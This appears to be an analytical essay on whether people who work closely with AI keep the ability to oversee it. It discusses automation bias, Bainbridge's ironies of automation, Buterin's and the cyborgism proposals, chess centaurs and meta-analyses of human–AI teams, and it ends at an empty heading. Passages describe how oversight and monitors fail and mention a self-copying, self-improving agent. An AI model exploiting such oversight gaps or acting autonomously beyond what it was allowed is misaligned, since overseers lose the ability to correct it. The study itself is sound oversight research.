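# Whether humans who work closely with AI keep or lose the ability to oversee it

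## What does it mean to oversee a machine one thinks with?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is a person's ability to notice that an AI system is going wrong and to correct or stop it. Companies and governments rely on it as a safeguard, and the EU's AI Act requires it for uses it classes as high-risk. Engineers and psychologists were already writing about the people who watch over automatic factories and cockpits in the early 1980s. Since then, overseers have come to do much more of their own thinking through the machine. People read AI summaries instead of documents and hand whole tasks to AI agents, and some users of brain implants depend on AI to complete what they intend. Researchers disagree about whether people in these positions can still check the machine.

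An analyst might have to approve or reject a conclusion that an AI system has drawn from two hundred documents. She has no time to read them, so she reads a two-page summary from the same system. The summary omits a document that contradicts the conclusion. She has the authority to reject the conclusion but sees no reason to, so she approves it because it follows well enough from what she has read.

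British asylum officials work with a milder version of this arrangement. Since April 2026 the Home Office has used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. According to a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the tool does not decide claims, and officials must still read all the evidence. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that because the tool generates new text, its summaries can omit facts relevant to a decision.

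The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists in the 2024 pilots checked every AI summary before an official saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Officials who used the remaining summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster per case than a comparison group, and a sample of decisions showed similar quality in both groups. The finding on quality is less reassuring than it sounds, because the specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad, so the pilots hardly tested whether officials would have caught them. The officials interviewed did not think the summaries had influenced them, but people are bad at noticing that kind of influence on themselves.

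### The right to decide and the ability to decide

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes cases in which people had the authority to overrule a system but rarely could in practice. In one case, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers officially supervised every classification and had the power to override it, but they had excessive workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

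In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what would make such a supervisor effective. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and derive four conditions from that purpose.

The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that nobody will consider. They need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. This does not require perfect knowledge, but the analyst with her two-page summary knows too little even for that. They need self-control, the capacity to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find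 the work so dull that their mind wanders, and then the oversight fails even though the controls work and the screens show everything. Last, they need fitting intentions, which means they must want to reduce the risk. According to the EDPS, this condition was not met in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands for supposed welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019. Staff could have stopped faulty notices, but management rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy.

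Sterz and colleagues treat all four as matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. They also observe that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are the usual philosophical conditions for moral responsibility. An overseer who lacks one of them may therefore be blamed for a bad outcome without being morally responsible for it.

The current restatement is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity with people assigned to it, and measures its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. It recasts the older conditions as questions about monitoring and intervention. Monitoring depends on whether the relevant information reaches overseers, whether they notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly.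 Intervention depends on whether they have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether a suitable action is feasible within the time and cost the situation allows.

This version is more useful for finding where a particular arrangement fails. The analyst's case fails at the first question because the contradicting document never reached her, so training her to concentrate harder would not help.

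### In, on and over the loop

Most discussions of oversight sort people by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and produces decisions. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches the system make decisions and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets goals and reviews results afterwards. This last role is close to the "human-in-command" role that *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) takes from 2019 EU guidance.

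Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal one. Someone in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no decision without their contribution. Someone on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default and they can redirect it. One driver can occupy several positions in the same car. She is a gate when the car waits for her confirmation before changing lanes, and a switch when it picks its own route unless she overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to confirm or override it, but she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which is a form of control from over the loop.

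A person who must approve every decision is in the loop even if they click "approve" absent-mindedly, and Baum and Laux conclude that being in the loop does not by itself make someone an overseer. They go further and define oversight as an on-the-loop role, though they accept that one person can hold both roles. Their warning that being in the loop is not enough matters more than the stricter definition, because two officials can hold the same position and approve every case, but only one who reads the evidence properly can notice an error and stop it.

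Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described in-the-loop control as the present default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop supervision. One, speaking of the energy industry, expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grows.

### Coupling

We can't tell from any of these positions whether the overseer's judgement is her own. That depends on coupling, which means how much of her perceiving, judging and acting passes through an AI and how hard it would be for her to do without it.

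To help with the second half of this definition, Baum and Laux ask whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement independently. A radiologist who looks at a mammogram that an AI has flagged can also read the image and the patient's history for herself. A surgeon whose augmented-reality display overlays AI-generated tissue classifications on her view perceives boundaries she could not otherwise see. The radiologist thinks with the system, while the surgeon, in Baum and Laux's phrase, thinks through it. The difference is one of degree, and people can gradually move from one to the other. In the most telling example they give, an intensive-care clinician has worked with an early-warning system for a long time, and its predictions have reshaped her sense of what a patient in danger looks like. She draws on that sense even when she overrides an alert.

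The clinician's check on the system has lost independence. A check is independent to the extent that the checker's errors are unrelated to the system's. If the clinician has learned to see risk as the system represents it, she will tend to miss the patients it misses, so her agreement with it adds little information.

Four cases show how far coupling can go.

In the analyst's case, the AI supplies material and she decides. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) calls such arrangements "AI-in-the-loop", because human judgement remains at the centre, and identifies misinterpretation and over-reliance as the dangers. The analyst could do without the system by reading the two hundred documents herself, but that would take longer.

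The second person directs a delegated agent, an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on someone's behalf and chooses the steps itself. A programmer might ask one to fix a bug and find an hour later that it has edited thirty files. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user must pursue her own goal, grant permissions and foresee consequences all at once, while the agent produces steps faster than she can review them. Many users develop approval fatigue, in which they get so many permission requests that they stop reading them.

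A brain–computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into commands or text, and in some cases also stimulates the brain. AI-assisted devices often share control with the user, combining her signal with an estimate of her goal to produce a single action, such as moving a robotic arm towards a cup. She has no summary to read or list of steps to approve. If paralysis leaves her no other way to reach for the cup, she also cannot easily stop using the device.

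The last case is a hypothetical mind in which machine components do part of the remembering or reasoning. In such a mind, the thought "something is wrong with this component" might depend on the component.

Delegation and implants make oversight difficult in different ways, so these cases don't belong on a single scale. Delegation moves the action away from the programmer, but her mind is as separate from the agent as it ever was, and she could judge its work independently if she saw enough of it and had the time. An implant brings the machine closer to its user. The BCI user sees the arm move at once but may find it hard to tell how much of the movement was hers. More visibility would help the programmer a good deal but the BCI user less, so evidence about one doesn't carry over to the other without further argument.

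### Bainbridge's argument

Four terms from research on automation recur in this debate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong, or to miss problems the machine did not flag. Experiments have found it even in experienced professionals.

Complacency means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. This can be reasonable, since attention is limited and a reliable system seems to need less of it. But Sterz and colleagues warn that a long run without bad consequences can become what earlier researchers called "learned carelessness".

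Situation awareness is knowing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Mitchell and colleagues say it declines when operators stop participating actively and only receive information.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person has let a machine take over. It matters for oversight because that skill is often the one the person needs to notice that the machine has failed. Automation bias can appear within minutes, whereas deskilling may take months or years.

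*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how these problems make one another worse. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew mainly on process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Failures tend to be unusual, so taking over requires more skill than ordinary running did, yet the operator has had less practice. Physical skills fade without use, and a once expert operator who takes the controls may set the process swinging around its target, unable to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or he has misjudged his own correction. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture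 of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Bainbridge thinks monitoring may be the worse half of the operator's job, though it looks easier. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. The operator also has what she calls "an impossible task" in judging the computer's decisions. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than he does, and he cannot check those decisions one by one in real time. He can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, he has no good basis for that either.

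She based her argument on earlier studies and industrial experience, and AI systems differ from the controllers she knew. A plant operator can check a dial against a target value, but the analyst has no such reference value for a summary of two hundred documents, which if anything makes the analyst's position harder.

Her conclusion is less one-sided than its reputation suggests. Automation, she writes, gives the operator a task "only possible for someone who is in on-line control". This is a reason not to have people only watch, but it also suggests that someone who keeps doing part of the work, with a computer's support, might keep the skill and the current understanding of the process needed to take over. She describes one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

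### Two rival claims

One view holds that working closely with an AI stabilises oversight, because the person stays informed and in practice, learns how the system tends to behave, and can correct it early. The opposing view holds that such work erodes oversight, because the person keeps her role but gradually loses her attention, skill and independence. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer" and attribute this to extended use of AI systems.

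Good results from a person and an AI working together are not enough to show whether the person can still oversee the AI. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and its overseer catches 40 of the errors, so 10 get through. A better version then makes only 10 errors in 1,000, but the overseer now checks less and catches 2, so 8 get through. The results have improved, but the share of errors she catches has fallen from 80% to 20%, and she is poorly placed to stop the system if it starts to fail in a new way.

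Oversight is better measured by the share of the machine's errors that a person catches, together with the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly rejects. Both are necessary because someone who rejected everything would catch every error but be useless. The stabilising claim gains support if people who work closely with the AI catch at least as many errors as people who work at a distance from it, without more false alarms, and if they still do so when the failure is unfamiliar or when they have to carry on without the system. The erosion claim gains support if people accept wrong answers that they would have rejected on their own, if they catch a smaller share of errors as they work more closely with the AI, or if they perform worse without it than they did before they began to use it.

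Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. An afternoon-long experiment with participants who learned their trade before AI arrived could find that working closely with AI is harmless or even helpful, but it would provide little evidence about the people who come after them.

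## Why might close coupling keep humans in control?

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) proposed "very close coupling" between people and computers before the technology for it existed. At the time, someone with a problem might wait until the following week for the machine's answer. Licklider had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of what he called thinking time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted a computer to do that work alongside him while he set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

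Licklider contrasted this with systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate completely, in which the operators mainly did whatever the machine could not. Bainbridge later criticised leaving people with these leftover tasks. In Licklider's proposal, the person stays involved throughout the work and also handles the rare situations that nobody programmed for.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking eventually, and guessed that people would have about 15 years of joint thinking before then, though it might be "10 or 500". He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He offered coupling as a way to think better in the meantime, and anyone who offers it as a safeguard has to explain what happens once machines can do the work without people.

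### Buterin's argument

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks people will have to couple themselves to machines much more closely. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he worries that even a kindly superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would reduce people to the status of pets. His argument for avoiding this runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone will eventually build superintelligent AI, unless a world government becomes powerful enough to stop every small group with computers.
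2. Such an AI could think a thousand times faster than people, so no group of people working it with hand-held tools could match it.
3. People who merely gave it orders would not stay in charge for long, because they would know less than the machine and would be competing with groups that let their machines decide.
4. To keep real control over their future, people must therefore bring their own thinking into the machine's, with human feedback at every step and at much shorter intervals.
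5. Feedback at every step also gives people less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI, which makes it less likely to act against human values on its own.

He illustrates the third premise by asking the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Given enough time to talk, most adults could probably persuade the child to sign a paper that frees them.

Buterin's path begins with ordinary software, such as a drawing program in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture. Brain–computer interfaces come next, and he expects them to shorten the communication loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. After that he imagines biological improvements to the brain and eventually minds that run on computers.

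The first three premises are reasons to think that control from a distance will fail. They don't show that control from close up will work, and the second premise is a problem for both. If the machine thinks a thousand times faster than its user and she needs two seconds to judge a step, it can do the equivalent of about half an hour of human thinking while it waits. An implant would deliver her verdict sooner, but she would take just as long to reach it. Only the last stages of Buterin's path, in which people themselves think faster, would shorten that time.

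In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Buterin said he could be "totally wrong" about the route and that people should probably explore ten at once. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, before implants were good enough, and that a human part would slow a hybrid down as a bird would slow an aeroplane built around it. Buterin did not address the timing. He replied to the second objection that today's AI learns from text and video that people made, so human thinking may have something to contribute that the bird does not. He granted that competition might still squeeze the human part out.

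Buterin's more recent proposals need no implants. When a developer announced an AI agent in February 2026 that could earn money, improve itself and copy itself, Buterin objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs" (ForkLog, *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*). The next month, in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) asked for AI that works like a bicycle for the mind rather than a car that people fall asleep in. He wants software that lets users redirect an AI while it is working, and firm limits on what agents may do. For example, an agent with full access to its owner's money might be tricked online while buying coffee, so the owner should decide beforehand when it must ask her, or perhaps an independent model, for confirmation.

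This idea is more modest than merging. A person who confirms selected actions gives feedback at some steps, but the agent could still do most of the planning in between. Developers could build this kind of system now, but not the later stages of the 2023 plan.

### Cyborgism and the Loom interface

*Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) describes a form of coupling that already existed when it was written. Kees and janus wanted to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without making AI more autonomous. They used base models, which are language models trained only to predict how a text continues and not yet tuned to follow instructions.

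A base model has no goal of its own. It can lose the thread of an argument or drift from history into science fiction, and after one mistake it may well make more. Most developers treat these habits as faults to fix. Kees and janus prefer to keep the model as it is because it has wide knowledge and produces surprising ideas. They want a person to supply the purpose, the long-term memory and the contact with reality. They call the combination a cyborg, though it involves no implant, and write that the person controls it because "the human is the only one steering".

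Their main example is Loom, an interface that janus, a pseudonymous researcher, built for writing with GPT-3. Suppose a researcher wants to find out how a system for monitoring AI might fail. She types the start of a sentence and asks for eight continuations. In the *Loom plugin for Obsidian*, a note-taking program, one keystroke does this, and each continuation becomes a branch from where she stopped. Three are off the subject and four repeat what she already knows. The last suggests that the monitor and the AI might share a blind spot. She discards the other seven, changes a word in that one, and asks for eight more from there. If none of those are useful, she returns to an earlier point in the tree and tries a different branch.

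janus worked intensively with GPT-3 for about six months, usually choosing again within a paragraph and sometimes generating more than a hundred continuations before picking one. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages. janus wrote very little of the text by hand and still reported surprisingly precise control over it.

A choice among eight equally likely continuations carries three bits of information, since 2³ = 8. After ten such choices, the researcher has selected one path out of 8¹⁰, or about a billion, so she can greatly influence where the text goes without writing any of it.

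She is still choosing from what the model offers. If all eight continuations miss the most important way the monitor could fail, pruning won't add it, and she will have to think of it herself. The eight branches also come from one model, so they may all contain the same error.

If the researcher instead asks an agent for a report on how the monitor might fail, the agent decides what to read, which ideas to follow up and when to stop. In Loom she saw the ideas she rejected, but the agent may drop the idea about the shared blind spot without her knowing. Kees and janus worry that any preferences such a system has will affect the work through choices like this, which the user cannot see. An AI that only carries out orders and waits for the next one doesn't reassure them much, because it needs nearly all the abilities of a fully autonomous agent.

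### Three ways coupling could preserve control

Buterin, Kees and janus give several reasons for close coupling that are easy to confuse. A closely coupled person can correct the machine often, she may come to understand it by working with it, and the goals may remain her own. An arrangement can provide one of these benefits without the others. For example, a user who corrects a device all day may not know why it keeps going wrong.

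**Frequent correction.** A language model predicts what comes next from the text so far, so an early mistake makes later ones more likely unless someone removes it at once. The benefit depends on how many mistakes that person notices. In a 50-step task with an independent 2% chance of error at each step, the chance of a faultless result is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, if nobody checks. A person who catches and fixes 80% of the errors as they happen raises it to 82%. If fifty interruptions tire her so much that she catches only 20%, the chance is 45%. Buterin, in arguing for feedback at every step, assumes that she stays attentive. Loom helps a little because it generates no more text until she picks a branch, but she can still pick carelessly.

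People who spend hours a day with a model form detailed expectations of it, so they notice when it does something odd. janus goes further, claiming that "cyborgs are the most powerful human overseers", and says heavy users of GPT-3 knew by 2020 that models reason better when they write out their steps, about two years before most people recognised it. This is one enthusiast's account, and it includes no comparison with people who studied the same models in other ways. A fairer test would be to ask experienced users and newcomers to predict which of a model's answers will be wrong. Bainbridge's observation that people remember best what they use often gives some reason to expect the experienced users to do better.

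Long use can also draw a person's judgement towards the machine's, as with the intensive-care clinician whose sense of danger had come to follow her warning system. One reader who had tried something similar to Loom warned in the comments on *Cyborgism* that the barrier between the user's thoughts and the generated text disappears. janus knew the experience and had designed interfaces to encourage it. This may be good for writing fiction, but it is bad for oversight because a person who can't tell which ideas came from the machine doesn't know which ones to check. janus found that seeing several continuations side by side partly broke the immersion, since each looked like one arbitrary possibility among many. Designers of other tools could copy that feature.

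If a base model has no goals of its own, only the user's goals direct the work. One could test this by giving two people with opposite goals the same model and the same opening sentence. If each person reaches the conclusion they intended, they are steering, but if both drift to the same conclusion, some of the direction is coming from the model. Kees and janus admit that much of the evidence for their approach is anecdotal. One sympathetic reader replied that the claim about human steering is false if stated unconditionally, because some of the steering happens within the model's contributions.

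Even that experiment would miss the hardest case, in which a user's aims shift in response to the model's suggestions but still feel like her own. janus almost always expects a project's purpose to change while the work is under way. Licklider noticed an early form of the problem when he wrote that if a person and a computer both recall relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests what the person was already inclined to do, it is hard to say who contributed what.

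### What the proponents concede

Kees and janus describe several ways their plan could undo itself. The most basic is that useful tools tend to become agents. In their example, a missile's designers can improve its shape and sights, but its accuracy is limited because they cannot predict the wind. They can get past this limit by adding a computer that corrects the course in flight, but then the missile does part of the aiming. Each such change is a sensible improvement, but enough of them turn the tool into an agent that nobody set out to build.

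People can also record how a human steers an AI and use the records to replace the human. Loom would produce unusually good records for this, because every choice comes with the alternatives that the user rejected. Kees and janus call the temptation to do this strong, yet their own longer-term plan includes training models on such records to bring them more "in sync" with their users. Similarly, according to *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a critique by the makers of a rival voting system, Buterin proposed in February 2026 that people in online organisations let personal AI agents trained on their past actions vote for them. He wanted to remedy low turnout, and such an agent might often vote as its owner would have. But unless the owner keeps checking its votes, it lengthens the feedback distance he had complained about that same month.

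Kees and janus finally concede that nobody has a formal test for who is steering. They say people might build a system in which the human no longer sets the direction, and that for now the only protection is the good judgement of the researchers involved. Another commenter thought this was the most fundamental objection to the idea. It is a problem for the claim about goals, because although researchers can count the errors a person catches and test how well she predicts a model's behaviour, it may be hard to tell whether she has gradually stopped steering.

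### Coupling after the turn to agents

Since 2023, developers have moved in the direction that Kees and janus warned against. They now tune most of the models people use to follow instructions, and they increasingly train them to carry out long tasks as agents. An agent that pursues an objective is designed to do some of the steering, so the strongest claim for cyborgism no longer describes ordinary use. Users can still correct an agent often if it pauses or accepts interruptions, but they have less chance to learn its habits because they see fewer of its choices.

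Some researchers are trying to build collaboration back into agents. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that people and AI do AI research together and improve each other's abilities, as an alternative to AI that improves itself without human involvement. They expect this approach to bring faster progress, more transparency and more steerability. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) takes up the idea with AutoInteract, a method that trains agents on multi-turn programming tasks in which a simulated user answers questions, gives feedback and changes requirements. Agents trained this way did significantly better than baselines on algorithmic and software engineering tasks.

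Better collaboration of this kind should make correction easier, since an agent that asks what its user meant gives her a chance to stop a misunderstanding early. However, the reported gains are in solving tasks, and an agent could solve more tasks while its user caught a smaller share of its errors. The training method also depends on models of users learned from real interaction histories, which is close to what Kees and janus feared. A model that can simulate the user well enough for training might one day do her job.

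Weston and Foerster's argument also depends partly on AI's current limits. They expect co-improvement to be faster and safer because AI is "not mature enough yet" to improve itself fully and is prone to misalignment. Misalignment might still be a reason to keep people involved once AI matures, but co-improvement can be faster only while people still have something to add.

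## Do human–AI teams still do better than the AI alone?

People add something to an AI's work only if the two together do better than the AI would by itself. It is easier to show that a person does better with the AI than without it. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, write the two results as formulas. Let P(H) be the performance of the human alone, P(A) that of the AI alone, and P(H+A) that of the two together. Then

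- augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)
- synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

where max{P(H), P(A)} is the better of the two solo results. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI 85%, and the doctor with the AI's advice 80%. Augmentation is +10 percentage points, so the AI has helped the doctor. Synergy is −5 points, so the patients would have done better with the AI alone. A trial that never tested the AI alone would show only the gain.

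If doctors do better with the AI than without it, which is called augmentation, that is a reason to give them the AI. The argument for keeping doctors involved because they improve the AI's results requires synergy, meaning that the two together do better than either does alone.

### Centaurs in chess

The longest record of human–AI teams comes from chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game. Players came to call such a team a centaur. As Ciancarini and Pareschi describe it, the engine was meant to calculate tactics and catch blunders, while the human supplied strategy and long-term plans.

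Between 2005 and 2008 organisers held eight "freestyle" chess tournaments open to humans, engines and centaurs (teams of humans and engines). Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that centaurs consistently took first place, even though engines were already stronger than any human. Research they cite found no correspondence between players' results in human and freestyle tournaments, and Kasparov later wrote that managing several engines well could make up for weaker chess. This makes the centaurs' victories hard to interpret, because a team running several engines might beat a single one even if the person adds little.

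In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves in 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. When he ranked the performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's own choice, freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100. When he ranked them by average size of error, freestyle entrants fell slightly short of the engines. However, the engines that did best on this measure had an advantage, because they played in a series of test matches with slower time limits than the freestyle games. Regan's evidence suggests that centaurs in the late 2000s were about as good as the best engines, perhaps a little better, but it doesn't support the idea that they were far ahead.

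Engines kept improving after the freestyle tournaments ended, and results in correspondence chess suggest that the human partner now adds less. Games last months or years, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines, so the strongest players all work with them. Hans Berliner won the 5th world championship, when players used printed reference books, with a score of +12, meaning twelve more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes how he won the 32nd with a score of +2, where one of his two wins came from a clerical error.

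Edwards remembers when research could still win games. In one game he found a rook move that a leading book on the opening had missed. Engines of the time could not calculate far enough ahead to show the move's value. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move, which he calls "human inspired and computer confirmed". He thinks neural-network engines put an end to such wins within a couple of years.

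In the 32nd final he tried slow manoeuvring behind a fixed wall of pawns, the one approach he thought might still work. He spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance a pawn by one square. He believed he could force it forward another square, but that would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

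The next final, the 33rd championship, ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins, according to Gian-Maria Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). All ten wins were against A. S. Dronov, a former champion who died during the event, and the ten players who received them shared the title. Tani (2026) reported that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

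These players may still contribute something. Most experts think that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a team that plays slightly better than an engine alone may get no better results. All the finalists also use engines, so the results compare one human–engine team with another, never with an engine alone. To find out what the person adds, someone would have to match an experienced correspondence player against an unattended engine on the same hardware, preferably from unbalanced starting positions that make draws less likely. The finals do show that differences in human skill, which once gave Berliner a three-point lead over the field, no longer separate one finalist from another.

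### What a weaker partner could still contribute

Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated centaurs, or human–AI chess teams, to find out how much a weaker partner could add in principle. The human's stand-in was Maia, a program trained on human games to play as people do, at the level of a strong player just below master. Its partner, Leela, learned entirely by playing against itself. When the two programs chose different moves, a third program, the manager, decided which one the team would play.

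Each team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish. The score was the share of points won, with half a point for a draw. Shoresh and Loewenstein began with partners of similar strength:

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Both, with a strong engine as manager | up to 0.50 |
| Both, with a manager trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
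| Both, with an "oracle" as manager | 0.80 |

The strong engine was a surprisingly poor manager. It would have scored 0.94 playing alone, but as manager it could only pick between two proposed moves, and making it stronger barely helped. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, and so steered the team into positions that Maia and Leela could not handle. The trained manager did better without seeing the proposed moves. It had learned which partner to rely on in which kind of position. Kees and janus expected people who spend long hours with a model to acquire this sort of knowledge, and the simulation is some evidence that it is useful on top of knowledge of the subject. The manager did pick up some chess, however. For example, it paid more attention to pieces under attack, though nobody had taught it how the pieces move.

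Then they kept Maia the same and paired it with increasingly strong versions of Leela. With the first of these, both managers still beat Leela alone, but with the next two neither did. Even then, the oracle made large gains. It rarely chose Maia's move, so a few decisions must have accounted for most of Maia's contribution.

The oracle's score is a generous estimate of what a person could achieve, because the oracle chose by playing out the rest of the game against an exact copy of the opponent, which no real overseer can do. The simulation also included no people, who could do more than choose between two finished proposals. Still, it separates two easily confused explanations for a team's failure. The weaker partner may have nothing to add, or nobody may be able to identify its useful contributions in time. The second explanation was correct in these games, and the problem got worse as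 the machine improved because useful interventions became rarer.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Chess is unlike most of the work people do with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a broader range of tasks. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

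Because the experiments used different scales, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses differences in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64), which is augmentation, but worse than the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy.

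The average conceals a sharp split. Where the human alone was better than the AI alone, the team beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the team fell short of it (g = −0.54). One experiment shows the difference well because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
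| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This judgement mattered a great deal because, in more than 95% of the systems they looked at, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution.

A rough calculation supports this. If the human's errors had been unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them would have been right on 95% of the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19) and 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45). The bird team came fairly close to its limit, while the review team fell far short. But the 88% overstates what the review team could have achieved. A review is either fake or genuine, so a person who is right 55% of the time does little better than a coin flip. A coin flip would also be right in about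 half the cases the AI gets wrong, but it wouldn't help anyone identify those cases.

The type of task also mattered. When people had to decide between fixed options, the teams did worse (g = −0.27). According to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the tasks they did worse on included classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients. When people had to create something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 results, and the true effect could easily be zero. The difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think teams do better at creating because it combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. An official who oversees an AI by approving its recommendations is deciding between fixed options, the type of task on which teams did worse.

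Two common remedies, having the AI explain its answers and having it report its confidence, did not detectably improve the teams' performance. Dividing the work beforehand, so that each partner did the parts it was better at, looked more promising, but only three of the 106 experiments had tried it.

The headline figure may make human–AI teams look worse than they are. It comes from particular tasks and mostly from participants who were new to the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) tentatively found better results in experiments that told people how their decisions had turned out. The comparison is also strict because it measures the team against whichever partner did better alone, and a hospital choosing between a doctor and an AI may not know in advance which that will be. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared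 when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

### Generative AI

More recent evidence goes against reading that last result as an early sign that newer AI makes a better partner. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. Their October 2026 release covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

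In the 2026 analysis, teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second estimate rests on much less evidence because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with extreme results, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. The change from −0.23 in 2024 to −0.35 in 2026 doesn't establish that teams are falling further behind, because the intervals overlap and the tasks differ.

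Results were again better in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for both synergy and augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because those studies may have differed from the rest in other ways.

AI agents found the papers, screened them for eligibility and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model audited further samples. That agent disagreed with 10% of the screening decisions it checked and found no wrong figures. Vaccaro and colleagues concede that models from different companies may make similar errors, so the second model's agreement is weaker evidence than an independent human's would be. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the experiments tested people with weaker AI systems than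 they would use now.

### Forecasting teams

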